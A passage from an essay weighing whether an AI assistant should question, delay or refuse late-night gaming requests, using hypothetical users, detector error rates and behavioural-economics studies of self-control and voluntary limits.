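Whether asking does more good than harm depends on whom the assistant asks. In the example of a million users with a base rate of 0.15 percent, the detector flagged 11,335 people, 9,985 of them wrongly. If each question does one unit of harm, asking only the flagged users would do 11,335 units of harm and prevent 599,100. Asking all million users would prevent the same amount but do 1,000,000 units of harm.

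This leaves out what happens to people like Owen. At a quarter to one he will probably ask for the opening and then lose the benefit of a refusal, valued at 30 in the table. Even if all 1,350 people like him did this, the loss would be 40,500, far less than the harm prevented.

But refusing everyone the detector flags was a very bad policy, and a provider could also choose to follow every request. Compared with that, asking helps only if enough people choose to be held back. If *k* is the share of people like Owen who do, the condition is

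1,350 × k × 30 > 11,335

So at least 28 percent of them would have to ask the assistant not to help. If the question also made some contented players doubt themselves, raising its average harm to contented players to 3, the required share would be 77 percent. Either share is a lot to expect in the middle of the night. Owen is much more likely to accept help with stopping if the assistant asks at breakfast.

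### A limit set on Sunday and a request on Friday

On Sunday afternoon, Owen tells the assistant not to help him with the game after ten. At half past eleven on Friday, he asks it to lift the limit. Kanwal and Tran say such reversals are common.

The assistant has good reason to keep to what he said on Sunday. He was away from the game then and had time to think, and he set the limit because he expected to make this request. If the assistant lifts the limit whenever he asks, it has no effect. On Saturday morning, he will probably wish the assistant had refused.

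But Owen has as much right to decide on Friday as he did on Sunday, and he may know more. He might have Saturday off, or a friend he hasn't spoken to in a year might be online. His Sunday choice wasn't necessarily wiser, since he could have made it out of guilt or after reading an alarming article about gaming. The estimates of overuse can't settle the matter either, because Allcott and colleagues count any use beyond what people would have chosen in advance as a self-control problem, which already treats the earlier choice as the better one.

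With a cooling-off period, the assistant doesn't have to choose between the two. Suppose it agrees to lift the limit, but only after 20 minutes. Owen then decides at half past eleven whether to play at ten to twelve. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues argue that if temptation fades quickly, people are less tempted by something still several minutes away, so their choice is likely to be closer to what they really prefer. Owen can wait if his friend is online, but he may go to bed if he only wanted one more match because the last one had just ended.

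The delay has to be longer than the period over which the temptation extends. *Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) estimated this period from purchases on an American platform that sells dramas in one-minute episodes. Viewers who paid watched 82 percent more than they had intended, judging by the packages of tokens they bought. Temptation extended 6.6 minutes ahead on average, but this varied widely. If the period follows the distribution Bao used, a two-minute delay would be too short in about 70 percent of cases, a five-minute delay in 38 percent and a 20-minute delay in 6 percent. A later abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), raised the average to 11.2 minutes, so these shares are probably too low. A half-hour match may also tempt people for longer than a one-minute episode. Allcott and colleagues are still analyzing the different delays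 they assigned in their own experiment.

A delay can also do harm. Suppose Ruth set the same limit on Sunday because her sister was worried about her, and her league final starts at 11:30 on Friday night. A 20-minute wait could make her forfeit the match. The assistant could avoid this by letting users arrange exceptions in advance. If Ruth asks at noon for an exception for that match, she is asking long before the temptation arises. An open-ended exception would be less safe, because Owen could request one every afternoon just in case and then decide at midnight whether to use it.

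Better still, the assistant could settle this on Sunday by asking Owen whether a late request should lift the limit immediately, after 20 minutes or not until morning. His answer would authorize any delay, making it what Laukkonen and colleagues call consented guidance. But nobody should be bound indefinitely by one answer, so Owen should always be able to remove the limit from the next day onward, as participants could with Phone Dashboard. If he waits out the delay every Friday, the limit may be too weak, or he may not want it anymore. The assistant could ask him on Sunday whether to keep it.

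### People who never set a limit

The people with the worst problems may not adopt voluntary limits. Laibson (2018) points out that people who are unaware of their self-control problems prefer freedom and would never choose to bind themselves unless they were compensated. For example, someone who believes every night that they will stop after the current match sees no need for a limit.

Most participants in *Digital Addiction* seem to have been partly aware of their problem. They underestimated their future use by about 4 percent, and the model suggests that they underestimated temptation by about a quarter. *The Behavioral Economics of Social Media*, an earlier experiment with 629 people, also found that participants persistently underestimated their time on social media. But in *Digital Addiction*, being offered either the limit tool or the payments improved survey outcomes two to three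 times as much for participants with above-average signs of addiction as for the others. These results don't show whether the same help would benefit people who would not join such a study.

More people may set limits if someone offers them. Only 5 percent of the participants in *Digital Addiction* were already using an app to limit their phone use, far fewer than set limits when the surveys guided them through it. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require platforms to prompt users regularly or to set default limits that users can change, though Ruth would just have to turn hers off. Bao simulated a default limit with a small cost of opting out, a compulsory break, and the removal of the smallest token package. Each increased the average benefit to viewers, from $0.21 to between $0.27 and $0.79. But the model assumes that viewers don't foresee their temptation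 and that their original plans reflect what is good for them.

Some people will decline every offer and never say they want to stop. An assistant has no evidence that they disown the desire, so refusing to help them would be ordinary paternalism. It can still raise a concern if they mention serious harm, such as losing a job. A provider that relies on voluntary limits has to accept that some of these people will come to harm that a refusal might have prevented. Allcott and colleagues think that voluntary limits may suit teenagers less well, because teenagers may not yet have settled views about how much use is good for them, and that parents can set limits instead.

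### When questions become nagging

A question that is harmless once can become irritating if the assistant asks it every night. If each question does Ruth one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal does 60, two months of nightly questions would harm her as much as one wrongful refusal. The benefits may also fade. *Before You Scroll Again* describes a study of smartwatch prompts in which screen time fell at first, but the reduction shrank over two weeks.

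Once Ruth has answered, the assistant learns very little by asking again. It should remember her answer and return to the subject only if something changes, for example if she says she wants to cut down. But if Owen says "no thanks" at midnight, the assistant has learned only what he wants at midnight. It could reasonably offer him a limit once more during the day, then let him decide whether to bring it up again.

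Limits should also expire, because Owen's wish to be held back may pass. The assistant could ask him after a month whether to renew the limit, and let it lapse if he doesn't reply.
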